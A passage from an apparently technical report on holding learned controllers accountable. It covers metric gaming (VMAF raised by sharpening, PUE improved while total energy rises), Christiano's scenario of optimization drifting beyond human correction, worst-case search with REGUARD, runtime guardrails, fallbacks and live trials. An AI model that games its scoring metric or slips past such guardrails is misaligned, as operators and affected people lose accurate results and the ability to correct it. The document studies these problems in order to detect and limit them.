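In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form) depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often the measure is wrong by a large amount. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) points out that the thickness of the goal's own tail matters too. An inspector will rarely have the data to estimate either tail, but can ask to see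 the controller's highest-scoring cases. If the measure sometimes scores cases far too high, a thorough search will have found those cases, and they will be near the top.

### Picture scores that rise without better pictures

The measured saving from YouTube's MuZero-RC was more than three times as large with PSNR as with VMAF, so the choice of quality score affects how large an improvement looks. Each score also has weaknesses.

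To work out PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, the software squares the difference between each compressed pixel and the original, then averages the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE). For ordinary video, with brightness values from 0 to 255:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a closer match. Suppose every pixel in a frame is off by 5, which few viewers would notice. The MSE is 25 and the PSNR is 34.2 decibels. In another version, 99% of the pixels are perfect, but the 1% that make up an actor's face are each off by 45, up or down. The MSE falls to 20.25 and the PSNR rises to 35.1, even though the face is badly distorted. PSNR doesn't account for the fact that some pixels matter more to viewers than others.

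VMAF, Netflix's attempt to do better, combines several measurements of a picture into a score that normally runs from 0 to 100, using weights that a program learned from viewers' ratings. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova et al. (2019) tried to raise the score artificially. They adjusted contrast or sharpened edges in four high-definition clips before compressing them, and used an automated search to find the adjustments that raised VMAF most while barely lowering an older score, SSIM. On a time-lapse clip of water and grass, VMAF rose from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. On a clip of a running crowd, one method failed and the other raised VMAF only slightly.

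Zvezdakova and colleagues thought the frames looked almost the same before and after, but had not yet tested this with viewers. Four clips are also too few to tell how often the trick works. The experiment is still a fair warning about learned controllers, because the search that found the trick used no knowledge of video. It only tried settings and kept those that scored well.

Netflix's explanation came a year later. Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, traces the problem to how VMAF handles "gain", the strength of detail in the new picture relative to the original. Compression usually weakens detail, so the gain falls below 1 and the score drops. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 gives a gain of 1.5, and VMAF rewards it as if the picture had kept more than all of its original information. Li's correction, called "no enhancement gain", stops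 the gain from counting above 1. Li switched off the usual cap of 100 to show the full effect on one small test frame:

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF with the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread out by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by an encoder tuned to VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

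The last two rows matter most for accountability. The tuned mode, which Google had added to the open-source encoder libaom, beat normal compression by almost 10 points under the original score but lost to it by almost 6 with the correction. An operator who used the original score both as the objective and to monitor results would have recorded a clear improvement.

On two sets of clips with viewers' ratings, the correction left VMAF's accuracy unchanged. But Li accepts that moderate sharpening can make a picture look better, and the corrected score excludes that improvement. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) describes the corrected score as vulnerable to preprocessing too.

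In June 2026 Netflix released a revised score. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VMAF v1* that the old version tended to favour higher resolution at low bitrates, even when this produced annoying blocky patches. The new one counts such added flaws as well as lost detail. It also counts banding (visible steps in what should be a smooth sky) and colour faults, and applies the 2020 correction by default, according to thenote.app's summary of the Netflix post. The old score did not count banding, and the trade publication Streaming Media shows the effect in two Netflix encodes with the same VMAF target of about 94, one of which has banding and has lost most of its film grain.

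Even with a better score for each frame, it is unclear how to average the scores. Netflix itself has listed this as an open question, Streaming Media reports, because a film with 90 good minutes and 5 poor ones still averages very well. If the good minutes score 95 and the poor ones 30, the average is 91.6, though viewers may remember the 5 poor minutes.

Even viewers' ratings are a proxy. Janowski and colleagues found that laboratories very rarely contradict one another about which of two clips looks better, which is good evidence for using ratings to rank clips. Companies often go further and treat any average rating above a fixed threshold as "good enough". But people who have agreed to judge clips in a laboratory may give repeatable ratings that miss what bothers someone watching at home.

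### Energy ratios that leave out water

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 12 GWh in total and 10 GWh for computing has a PUE of 1.2, and a site that used all its energy for computing would score 1.0. If the computing load stays the same, a cooling controller that minimises energy use also minimises PUE.

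PUE can improve while total energy use rises. Fans inside the servers usually count as computing equipment, and they spin faster in a warmer room. Suppose a controller lets the room warm up, which cuts the energy used by cooling and other overheads from 2 GWh to 1.7 GWh but raises the computing equipment's use from 10 GWh to 10.4 GWh. PUE improves from 1.20 to 1.16, but the site now uses 12.1 GWh instead of 12. An inspector should therefore ask for both totals as well as the ratio.

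PUE also ignores water. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical data centre that has an excellent PUE of 1.12 but uses mostly fresh, drinkable water for cooling. The companion measure, water usage effectiveness (WUE), divides water use by computing energy, usually in litres per kilowatt-hour. But operators may count either all the water that enters the site or only the water it consumes, according to *Estimating data center water use* (2026), so two sites' figures may not be comparable. Many operators could not include water in a controller's objective because they do not track how much they use. Sultana and Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond PUE*, cite a 2024 industry survey in which only 41% of operators tracked their water use.

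Neither ratio reflects where or when a site takes its water. A litre from a depleted aquifer counts the same as a litre of recycled wastewater. Sultana and Ahmed note that an estimated 40% of US data centres are in areas of high or extreme water stress. Evaporative cooling typically cuts summer peak cooling power by 25–35% compared with dry cooling. However, *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) points out that it also concentrates water use on the hottest days, when supplies are under most strain. An annual WUE doesn't show this peak because it is an average over the whole year.

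Reducing a data centre's on-site water use can increase water use elsewhere, because many power stations consume water too. Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, modelled this for Michigan by working out which generators would respond to a new data centre's demand. Air cooling nearly halved total water consumption compared with evaporative cooling, but it raised consumption at power stations by about a third, partly in other river basins. Residents of those basins would have no reason to connect the change with a data centre.

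A controller whose objective has no water term can choose a cooling setting that causes a net loss. Suppose a new setting saves 10 MWh of electricity at €80 per MWh, or €800, but uses 400 cubic metres more water. It breaks even when water is worth €800 / 400 = €2 per cubic metre. If the operator pays €1.50 per cubic metre, it spends €600 on the water and keeps €200. If the water is worth €3 per cubic metre to the people who share the supply, the setting uses €1,200 of water and loses €400 overall, even though the PUE improves by the same amount.

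A full account would subtract the water that power stations no longer need. At 2 cubic metres per MWh, that is 20 cubic metres, which changes the break-even price only slightly, to about €2.11. The trade-off can also be smaller. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes a 24-month trial of a hybrid cooling system that cut a site's WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour without reducing its energy efficiency.

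### Averages that hide the worst-served places

Delivery and ride companies often judge a dispatcher by average waiting time. Suppose a change shortens the wait by 1 minute for 99% of people and lengthens it by 20 minutes for the other 1%. The average gain is:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79 minutes

In a city of a million customers, if 10,000 people wait 20 minutes longer and everyone else waits one minute less on average, the dashboard shows an improvement because the average wait falls. The average would still improve as long as the added wait for those 10,000 people stayed below 99 minutes.

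Percentiles are often used to detect poor service, but they can miss the people served worst. Suppose everyone used to wait 30 minutes, and now 99% of people wait 29 minutes and the other 1% wait much longer. The 95th percentile (the wait that 95% of people do not exceed) falls from 30 minutes to 29 because the 1% lie beyond it.

Whether the change is unfair depends on who the 1% are. If they are a random 1% of customers each day, everyone gains over time despite an occasional bad day. If they live on one estate at the edge of town, the same 10,000 people lose every time. The average is the same in both cases, so the inspector needs waiting times for each place over several weeks.

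An average can also improve because the worst-served people drop out of it. If 90 customers wait 5 minutes and 10 wait 30, the average is 7.5 minutes. If the dispatcher stops serving those 10, the average over completed deliveries falls to 5 minutes. Lyft's test avoided this problem by counting the requests Lyft could not match to a driver.

### Could the drift go unnoticed?

Writing down the formula exposes all of these gaps. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that people may lose the ability to see or close them as optimization gets stronger. Christiano observes that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A police force can try many ways to reduce reported crime and keep the ones that work. It cannot do the same for actual crime, because much of it is never recorded. Machine learning can try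 far more strategies, which widens the difference between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

At first, reported crime and actual crime may fall together, since preventing crimes reduces reports. Later, the easiest remaining way to lower the number may be to discourage people from reporting. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to repair by reasoning, so they also find repairs by trial and error, and judge them by some other easy measure. There may never be a clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

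Christiano is writing about AI that runs much of society, whereas a fan controller cannot persuade people not to complain. But where few complaints arrive anyway, a controller can drift away from what people need without suppressing complaints.

People can judge a controller by a different measure from the one that trained it. Training needs a score quick enough to compute millions of times, but an operator can pay for a viewer study or a water survey once a year. Because the controller never trained on the study or survey, it has had no chance to learn to exploit their flaws. People also tend to stop using technology that plainly hurts them. The 2025 essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes a similar point about culture, arguing that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and that this creates counter-pressure.

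VMAF's history mostly supports the reply, since outsiders published the trick in 2019 and Netflix published a correction in 2020. But those outsiders had the score's code and the original videos, and could look at the pictures. Outsiders have no comparable access to most controllers in the inventory, and the people harmed show no visible signs of it. The second measure also becomes less useful if engineers keep adjusting the training until the controller does well on it, though a yearly survey gives them few attempts.

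A bad proxy may persist even after people notice it. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) lists possible reasons, including short-term incentives, lobbying by those who benefit, real doubt about whether things are worse, and dependence on the system. In Clarke's example, a police chief sees that an algorithm is producing bad results but keeps it because reported crime would rise without it. A data-centre manager whose bonus depends on PUE would face a similar choice about saving water. In a comment, AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned the police example, asking whether people would prefer more crime and higher costs to a biased algorithm. Clarke agreed that the algorithm might sometimes be the better choice.

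For today's narrow controllers, the reply is probably stronger than the argument, provided that somebody pays for the second measure.

### Repairing the objective

An operator can close a gap with a constraint, an added cost or a floor for each subgroup.

A constraint sets a limit, such as a maximum volume of water per day, without requiring anyone to agree on a price for water. But nothing in the constraint keeps a controller well below the limit when using more water saves energy. As Sultana and Ahmed observe, a site can take the maximum its permit allows and still have a clean record. The limit can also be loose. In their example, a data-centre campus in Yorkville, Illinois, the latest projection is 42,500 gallons a day, but the city's penalties start at 71,400. If installed there, a learned cooling controller could use 68% more water than projected without breaking the limit.

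The formula can include the missing need as an added cost. If water were priced at €3 per cubic metre, the controller in the example above would reject the new setting. But someone has to choose the price, and a price that is right in a wet April will be too low in a dry August. Sultana and Ahmed, who are designing an audit score for data centres, would give water more weight in regions under water stress.

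A summed score also lets good results in one area offset a serious failure in another. In Sultana and Ahmed's scheme, legal compliance carries 15% of the weight, so a site that scored 0 for compliance and 90 for everything else would get 76.5 out of 100. They therefore propose that any unresolved major violation should cap the total at about 40. Penalties in the formula do little to protect small groups either. In the waiting-time example, the formula would have to weight each minute lost almost five times as heavily as each minute gained before the change stopped counting as an improvement.

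A subgroup floor requires that no listed group, such as the residents of a district, ends up worse off by more than a set amount. It works only if the list contains the right groups. If the 1% who wait longer all live in a district with 5% of the customers, a fifth of that district waits 20 minutes longer and the rest wait 1 minute less. The district's average wait rises by 3.2 minutes, and the floor detects the change. If the same people are spread evenly over 20 districts, the average wait falls by 0.79 minutes in every district, so the floor does not detect their longer waits.

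Smaller groups would help, but their averages are noisy. If individual waits typically vary by 15 minutes, the average of 50 deliveries will vary by about 2 minutes by chance alone, so a strict minimum service level would raise many false alarms. The operator may also lack the data to define the groups that matter, such as disabled customers. And if the rule limits the gap between groups instead of setting a minimum for each, the operator can comply by making the best-served group wait longer.

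## Searching for worst cases and limiting a running controller

An operator with a sound objective still has to show how well the controller meets it, and usually does so with an average score over recorded conditions. The averages in the waiting-time examples above hid people who were in the data, but a test average may also miss the worst conditions because they were never recorded.

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes a failure of Sage, a learned congestion control algorithm. On recorded internet and mobile connections, Sage came within 1.7% of the best of three hand-written algorithms on average. But on a fast link that occasionally lost a packet, it delivered 94% less data per second than BBR, one of the three. Packet loss often means that a link is congested, so Sage cut its sending rate sharply, even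 though this link had plenty of spare capacity. An operator who tested Sage only on the recorded connections would not have discovered this problem.

Collecting more recordings helps only a little. If each of the 48 pieces of a video could arrive at any of ten speeds, there would be 10⁴⁸ possible sessions. The controller also changes the conditions it faces, since a sender that slows down shortens the queue it measures a moment later. Nobody can list all these cases, so a tester has to search for the bad ones.

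### Why a low score does not prove a fault

Every controller does badly on a broken link. REGUARD, the tool that Hè and colleagues built, therefore searches for high regret, the gap between what the controller achieved and the best that was achievable under the same conditions. For a scenario e, meaning a sequence of conditions:

R(e) = J(best reference policy; e) − J(controller; e)

J is the total reward expected over the scenario, and a reference policy is an established method that REGUARD runs for comparison.

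Sage's reward at each step is 0.60 × rate + 0.25 × delay score − 0.15 × loss, where rate, delay score and loss each range from 0 to 1. The rate is the share of the link's capacity that the sender uses, and the delay score is 1 when packets do not wait in a queue. The weights are real, but the measurements in this table are invented.

| Link | Sender | Rate | Delay score | Loss | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
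| Failing link | Sage | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Failing link | Best reference | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Fast link, rare loss | Sage | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Fast link, rare loss | Best reference | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

Sage's engineers need to see its result on the fast link, where its regret is 0.50. A search for low rewards would stop at the failing link instead, where Sage earns its lowest reward but has a regret of only 0.03, because no alternative did much better.

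### How REGUARD searches

The operator first sets limits on the scenarios, such as a maximum rate of packet loss or a cap on how quickly capacity can change. REGUARD then runs two searches, one inside the other.

The outer search looks for the scenario in which the controller's regret is highest. It is itself a reinforcement learning program, with the controller's regret as its reward. It builds a scenario one step at a time, for example by choosing the link's bandwidth for the next interval. The controller under test stays fixed during the search.

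The inner search finds the best reference policy for each scenario. For Sage, REGUARD runs the hand-written algorithms BBR, Cubic and NewReno alongside it, each on its own emulated link, and makes the same changes to every link at the same time. The second controller, Park, named after the set of training problems mentioned earlier, assigns incoming jobs to ten servers of different speeds. REGUARD compares it with three simple rules, such as sending each job to the server that would finish it soonest.

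REGUARD compares Pensieve, which chooses video quality, with a stronger baseline. It tests every combination of six quality levels for the next few pieces of video, using the bandwidth that the scenario will actually provide, and keeps the best. A real controller doesn't have this information, so part of Pensieve's measured regret is probably unavoidable.

Hè and colleagues prove a bound on how far the result can fall short of the true worst case. Let ε be the most by which the outer search misses the highest regret available to it. Let δ be the most by which the chosen reference falls below the best one in the true worst scenario. Then:

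largest regret − regret of the scenario found ≤ ε + δ

If REGUARD measures a regret of 50 points, with ε = 5 and δ = 3, the largest regret lies between 50 and 58. The proof also assumes that some scenario satisfies the operator's limits, that a worst one exists, and that all the rewards are finite.

The lower figure is much more reliable than the upper one, because anyone with the controller can replay the scenario and measure the 50 points again. The upper figure depends on ε, and Hè and colleagues do not claim that their search always gets within a given ε. REGUARD is therefore better at proving a fault than at showing that a controller is sound, since a small regret could mean a sound controller or a weak search. "Best" means best among the references, so a flaw shared by all the references will not show up as regret.

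### Turning failures into rules

A scenario with high regret shows that the controller did badly over a whole session, but not which decisions were to blame. REGUARD works this out and writes rules to correct them:

1. It compares the controller's decisions with those of the winning reference in the same scenario. It marks a state as risky if regret for the session exceeds a threshold and the reference did better from that state.
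2. It labels each state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". It abstains if the regret is small or the right direction is unclear.
3. It learns rules that predict the label from the controller's own readings, with thresholds taken from normal traffic, such as "among the lowest 10% of delivery rates".
4. While the controller runs, REGUARD checks each reading against the rules. If one matches, it nudges Sage's sending rate by a fixed amount, or restricts Pensieve or Park to a set of safe choices and takes the one the controller ranks highest. Otherwise it leaves the decision alone.
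5. It searches again, this time against the protected controller, and relearns all the rules from the combined results.

One of Sage's rules applies when packet loss has just surged, delay is still low and the delivery rate has fallen into its lowest tenth. The low delay suggests there is no queue, so under the rule Sage should send more aggressively. The rule addresses a failure seen in one test, where a link dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second. Sage cut its congestion window, the amount of data it may have in transit, from 261 packets to 11 and took 9.15 seconds to restore the window to half its earlier size, compared with 0.05 seconds for BBR.

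In the scenarios that REGUARD found, Park sent 76.3% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of Park's decisions. On normal workloads, the slow server received 5.6% of jobs. An engineer can read the corresponding rule, which flags a small job that arrives while the slow server has a backlog and a fast one has room. An operator can therefore explain a specific mistake to a forum, even though the controller is still a neural network.

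### What REGUARD found

| Controller | Average gap on normal recordings | Average gap in REGUARD's scenarios | Share of that gap removed in the first round | Average gap found after three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pensieve (log scale) | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85.0% | 1.24 |
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% | 2.4% |

Hè and colleagues summarise the losses as 43–64% of what was achievable. Park and Sage supply the two ends of that range, while the detailed Pensieve results are on a logarithmic scale and do not convert to a percentage. The last column comes from fresh searches against the protected controllers, which is a harder test than replaying the old failures. (Park's three-round run started from a gap of 33.5%, lower than in the main results.)

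The Pensieve figure needs some caution because its gap, on the original scale, is over 5,600 times the normal one, and some of the scenarios are close to a complete outage. In the largest mismatch, Pensieve requested a 4,300-kilobit-per-second version when the link carried about 1 kilobit per second, so a four-second piece would take nearly five hours to arrive. The reference chose the 300-kilobit version, which would take 20 minutes. The regret is very large, but no viewer would wait for either. Measuring regret excludes cases where every method does equally badly, but it can still include cases where one is hopeless and another is even worse. An inspector should therefore ask what limits the operator set on the scenarios.

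The rules also protected the controllers unevenly. On difficult scenarios from Indago, a rival search tool, the rules removed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's. All these tests ran on a laboratory server.

### Proof, random testing and retraining

Formal verification tries to prove that a controller behaves properly for every input in a range, including inputs that no test has covered. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) applies it to Orca, a learned controller that adjusts the congestion window set by the hand-written algorithm Cubic. Orca outputs a number a between −1 and 1 and multiplies Cubic's window by 2^(2a), so it can shrink the window to a quarter of its size or enlarge it fourfold.

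Suppose engineers want Orca never to exceed Cubic's window when packets have queued for 20 to 40 milliseconds, which requires the neural network's output, a, to be at most 0. The verifier passes the whole range of delays through the network and calculates a range that must contain every possible output. A range of −0.6 to −0.1 proves that Orca meets the requirement. A range of −0.6 to 0.1 does not, though Orca may still meet it, because the calculated range can include outputs that never occur.

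A failed proof does not show how to repair the controller, so C3 uses the size of the miss, 0.1 in this example, as a penalty during training. Orca left much of the link unused when Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to its delay readings. With C3's training, the 95th-percentile queueing delay was up to 78% lower than Orca's, at a similar use of capacity.

Such a proof covers single decisions, but a series of reasonable decisions can still add up to a slow download. To verify a whole session, engineers have to model the network as well as the controller. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, explains that such tools work only over a limited number of steps because their approximation errors compound. If each step widened the calculated range by 10%, the range would be 117 times as wide after 50 steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds that one common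 approach, encoding the neural network exactly, does not scale to large neural networks. For Sage, the model would have to include its 69 inputs, the Linux software that sends the packets and the network queue, over hundreds of round trips.

A proof can also be about the wrong property. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes whiRL 2.0, a tool that checks properties of a learned congestion control algorithm called Aurora, such as whether it slows down when it keeps losing packets. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, rechecked four of the published properties and got a different result. They traced the error to a property that the whiRL researchers had written incorrectly in the tool's language, and the researchers confirmed the mistake. An inspector who receives a proof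 should therefore ask for the property in plain words and have someone else translate it into the tool's language.

Random testing needs no model, yet it exposed an average gap of 40.7% in Sage, about two-thirds of what REGUARD found. For Park, neither it nor any other rival method found an average gap above 7.1%. Random testing also doesn't show how much worse the worst case might be. It is still a sensible first check for an inspector with a small budget, as long as the reference methods are run on the same scenarios. Without that comparison, many of the scenarios that look bad will simply be ones with broken links.

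Once a tester has found a failure, the usual remedy is to retrain the controller on it. But a neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so teaching Sage to send faster on lossy links also changed what it did on good ones. Retraining recovered only part of the lost throughput. With the worst of the retraining methods that Hè and colleagues tried, Sage's gap on normal recordings grew to roughly 15 times its original size, which would turn 1.7% into about 25%. Park's gap barely grew, from 0.3% to about 0.5% at most. REGUARD's rules slightly reduced the gap on normal recordings for all three controllers. An operator that retrains after an incident should repeat all the earlier tests as well as the one that failed.

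### Limits while the controller runs

No search before launch will find every failure, so the operator also needs guardrails that work while the controller is running. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, sort the possible checks by what they examine:

- **Inputs:** whether the readings resemble the training data.
- **Outputs:** whether each decision is permissible, and whether similar readings lead to similar decisions.
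- **Behaviour:** whether the system as a whole works well. For example, a learned rule for what to keep in a cache should at least beat choosing at random.

When a check fails, the software can log the event, switch to a fallback, retrain the model, or stop less important tasks to free up resources. Logging alone does not protect anyone, but an inspector can use the log to see how often each guardrail acts.

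*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) is an early general version that Microsoft researchers built for cloud servers. It separates the part of a controller that learns and predicts from the part that acts. The acting part runs on its own schedule, so it can still take a safe action when the learning part is slow or broken. Every prediction has an expiry time. If the model performs badly, SOL replaces its predictions with cautious defaults.

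Wang and colleagues tested this on a controller that decides each second whether to run a customer's processors faster than normal. It speeds up some work but wastes power on the rest. They introduced faults on purpose:

| Fault | Safeguard | Effect without it | Effect with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of readings are impossible values | Discard readings outside the valid range | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
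| The model always picks the top speed, on work limited by the disk | Compare the actual reward with the reward expected at normal speed | Power rises 268% | Power rises 18% |
| A prediction arrives 30 seconds late | Return to normal speed after 5 seconds | Power rises 36% | Power rises 3% |

The range check caught the bad readings only because their values were impossible. A sensor stuck at a plausible value, like the faulty pipe thermometer discussed earlier, would pass. The final safeguard, which monitors the system's performance, can also act late. In a test with a memory controller, it took several minutes to restore acceptable service after the model went wrong, while a check on the model's accuracy avoided the problem. On a workload that the researchers designed to be difficult, that controller met its target only 90% of the time with every safeguard on, compared with 66% without any.

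Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties each check to a single controller. Several controllers on one server could each pass their own checks and together starve a customer's program of resources. Somebody has to write a check for the whole server, but the team behind any one controller has little reason to.

### Fallback and human takeover

SOL requires every controller to have a clean-up function that stops the controller and returns the server to a normal state. Engineers can call this function at any time, even if the controller has crashed. They do not need to know how the controller works, which matters because the person on duty at night probably did not build it.

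Stopping a controller abruptly can cause problems. According to Gamble and Gao, Google's data-centre cooling system transfers control gradually to avoid sudden changes in the plant. Its engineers also first limited the controller to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. An inspector therefore needs the current limits, since the launch limits may no longer apply.

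How much a person can do depends on the speed of the controller. The cooling system acts every five minutes, so an engineer could review a decision before the next one. Sage acts every 10 milliseconds, so it would make 6,000 decisions in the minute an engineer might take to notice a problem and switch it off. With fast controllers, a person can take over only by switching to the fallback, and automatic guardrails have to cover the time before that. The fallback also needs regular use, or the operator may discover during an emergency that nobody has updated it for the current equipment.

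### HELIOS and the price of a guardrail

HELIOS is a recent design that treats the controller as untrustworthy from the start. Ding and Wang (2026), in *HELIOS*, use a language model to write short programs that decide which cloud machines should run a company's services. As with AlphaEvolve, a simulator scores the programs and the best one survives. The winner then runs inside five guardrails:

- A service may go only to a machine with enough reserved capacity for it.
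- Premium services may never use spot machines, which are cheap but which the cloud provider can take back at any time.
- At most 5% of services may move in each five-minute step.
- A service must stay put for 30 minutes before the program can propose a move, and for another 30 minutes after one.
- If the program proposes something forbidden, the software drops the proposal or substitutes the nearest permitted action. If the program crashes, the software carries on without it.

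Ding and Wang prove that the central limits hold for any program, however bad. The proof is short because it does not depend on the program's code. For example, the software removes spot machines from the list of options before the program receives it, so no program can choose one for a premium service. Proving this is much easier than verifying a neural network, and an inspector could check the proof by reading the code that builds the list.

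In Ding and Wang's simulation, the guardrails kept premium services running when providers took back spot machines ten times as often as normal. Premium services were down or overloaded about 98% of the time without guardrails and 0.17% of the time with them, although the cost with guardrails roughly doubled from its normal level. Under normal conditions, the guardrails made little difference to reliability, with premium services down or overloaded 0.18% of the time without them and 0.16% with them. They also raised the cost of running 200 services for three days from $218 to $723, so a manager who saw only normal conditions would find it hard to justify keeping them.

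The experiment was only a simulation, and for two of the three providers, Ding and Wang assumed the lifetimes of spot machines rather than measuring them. They also removed all five guardrails at once, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

A controller can also obey every guardrail and still provide terrible service. One candidate program kept moving services off lightly used machines. The guardrails limited it to ten moves per step, but it made 2,052 moves, and services were down or overloaded 61% of the time. Ding and Wang count this as a success for the guardrails because the failure stayed bounded and the simulator could reject the program. In a live system, customers would still have experienced the outages and overloads.

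### People the reward leaves out

REGUARD uses the same reward formula to score the controller and the references. If the formula omits an affected party, that party's losses cannot appear in the regret. Suppose the controller and the best reference both earn 0.78, but a neighbour's video call loses 30% of its packets when it runs alongside the controller and 5% when it runs alongside the reference. The regret is zero, and a better search would not change that.

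This gap exists in the Sage experiment. Hè and colleagues state that its reward leaves "multi-flow fairness to future work", and they ran each sender alone on its own emulated link. The rules could even make matters worse for neighbours. In the second after the link dropped to 5 megabits per second, BBR's congestion window averaged 1,097 packets. A link that slow needs about two and a half seconds to carry so much data, and other people's packets could end up waiting behind it. Sage recovered far too slowly by its own reward, but some of the caution that REGUARD treats as a flaw may leave room for others. (How BBR affects other traffic is a question for measurement, which a later section covers.)

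Guardrails that engineers derive from the reward also miss what the reward leaves out. Saxena and colleagues suggest deriving a guardrail's performance measure automatically from the reward function, and note that fairness needs separate knowledge of the system. Wang and colleagues tell developers to monitor proxies for safety and to set acceptable limits "as justified by business needs", which may not include the interests of neighbours who are not customers.

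Even people included in the formula can lose out if it gives them little weight. HELIOS counts five minutes of bad service as a cost of $5 for a premium service and $0.50 for a standard one. When Ding and Wang simulated an outage at one provider, HELIOS gave premium services less downtime than a simpler method that always chose the cheapest machine after allowing for risk. Premium services make up about 30% of the total, so the published averages imply that standard services were down or overloaded about 0.48% of the time under HELIOS and 0.33% under the simpler method. The controller followed its objective, and none of the five guardrails sets a minimum level of service for standard customers.

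An inspector can partly get around this by changing the score. REGUARD needs to run the controller but not see inside it, and it can search with any reward the simulator can calculate. For Sage, the operator could put a video call on the same link, score each scenario by call quality, and search for cases where Sage harms the call far more than a reference controller does. The operator could then add a guardrail that slows Sage down in those cases, but someone first has to list the neighbour as an affected party.

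## Testing a live controller with the operator's own experiments

The searches and proofs described above mostly run in simulators or on laboratory equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of learned cooling and related methods, concludes that evidence from running systems lags behind the algorithms and that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulated results.

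An operator can get better evidence than outsiders, however closely they watch the service, because only the operator can decide at random which users, links, buildings or hours get the learned controller and which get the fallback. If the groups are large, they should differ only in the controller and by chance, so the controller probably caused any difference too big to be chance.

### Puffer

The most openly documented trial of this kind, now several years old, ran on Puffer, a free website that streamed live television. Stanford researchers built the site to compare rules for choosing video quality. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports that 63,508 people watched 38.6 years of video on it in about a year. The software randomly assigned each visit to a rule, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main comparison covered five rules over eight months and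 used 13.1 years of video.

| Rule | What is learned | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBA | Nothing; it follows the reserve of downloaded video | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | Nothing; it plans ahead from recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Nothing; a more cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | The whole decision, in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
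| Fugu | Only a prediction of how long each piece will take to arrive | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve did not beat BBA, the simplest hand-written algorithm. It stalled about a tenth less, but the margin of error on each rule's stalling was between ±13% and ±21%, and Pensieve's picture quality was worse. Pensieve was at a disadvantage because, unlike the other four rules, it did not receive the quality score of every available version of each piece of video. Fugu, which the Puffer team designed, did better than BBA on both measures. It combines a neural network trained on Puffer's traffic with a hand-written planner that chooses which version to send.

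In an earlier version of *Learning in situ* (2019), the team tested the rules over emulated connections and got a different ranking than in the live experiment. A copy of Fugu trained on those emulated connections performed terribly with real viewers.

Puffer also showed how much data a trial needs. Only 4% of the streams stalled, so a few bad connections could shift a rule's average. Even with a year of video for each rule, Yan and colleagues could not have told a 20% improvement in stalling from chance. Facebook had the same difficulty with far more traffic. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the company's test of a controller similar to Pensieve. According to Yan and colleagues, the controller raised the bitrate by 1.6% in a test of 30 million streams, but no change in stalling was detected.

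### Recent trials with users and calls

Microsoft Teams now uses a learned controller that estimates, every 60 milliseconds, how much data a video call can send. Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft introduced it in *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*. The company first ran the controller in shadow mode, where it made estimates without affecting calls, and then released it to increasingly large groups of users. In the final two-week test, Microsoft randomly chose which calls would use the learned controller, which handled more than 25 million calls.

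Among calls that users rated, the share rated poor fell from 1.8% to 1.6%, a relative reduction of 11.41%, or about two fewer poor calls per thousand. The automatic video score rose by only 0.05%, and the audio score barely moved. Microsoft had named the poor-call rate as its main outcome in advance, so the team could not have picked it afterwards because it looked best. But people who rate calls may differ from those who don't, and users who abandon a very bad call may never rate it.

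In a smaller trial, *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) tested LingXi, software that adjusts a video algorithm's settings as people watch, on 8% of a streaming service's traffic. Both groups used the old settings for the first five days. This is called an A/A test, and it reveals any difference between the groups that existed before LingXi was turned on. LingXi then ran for five days in one group, where stalling fell by 1.287% and bitrate rose by 0.103% relative to the other group.

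### When the comparison group changes too

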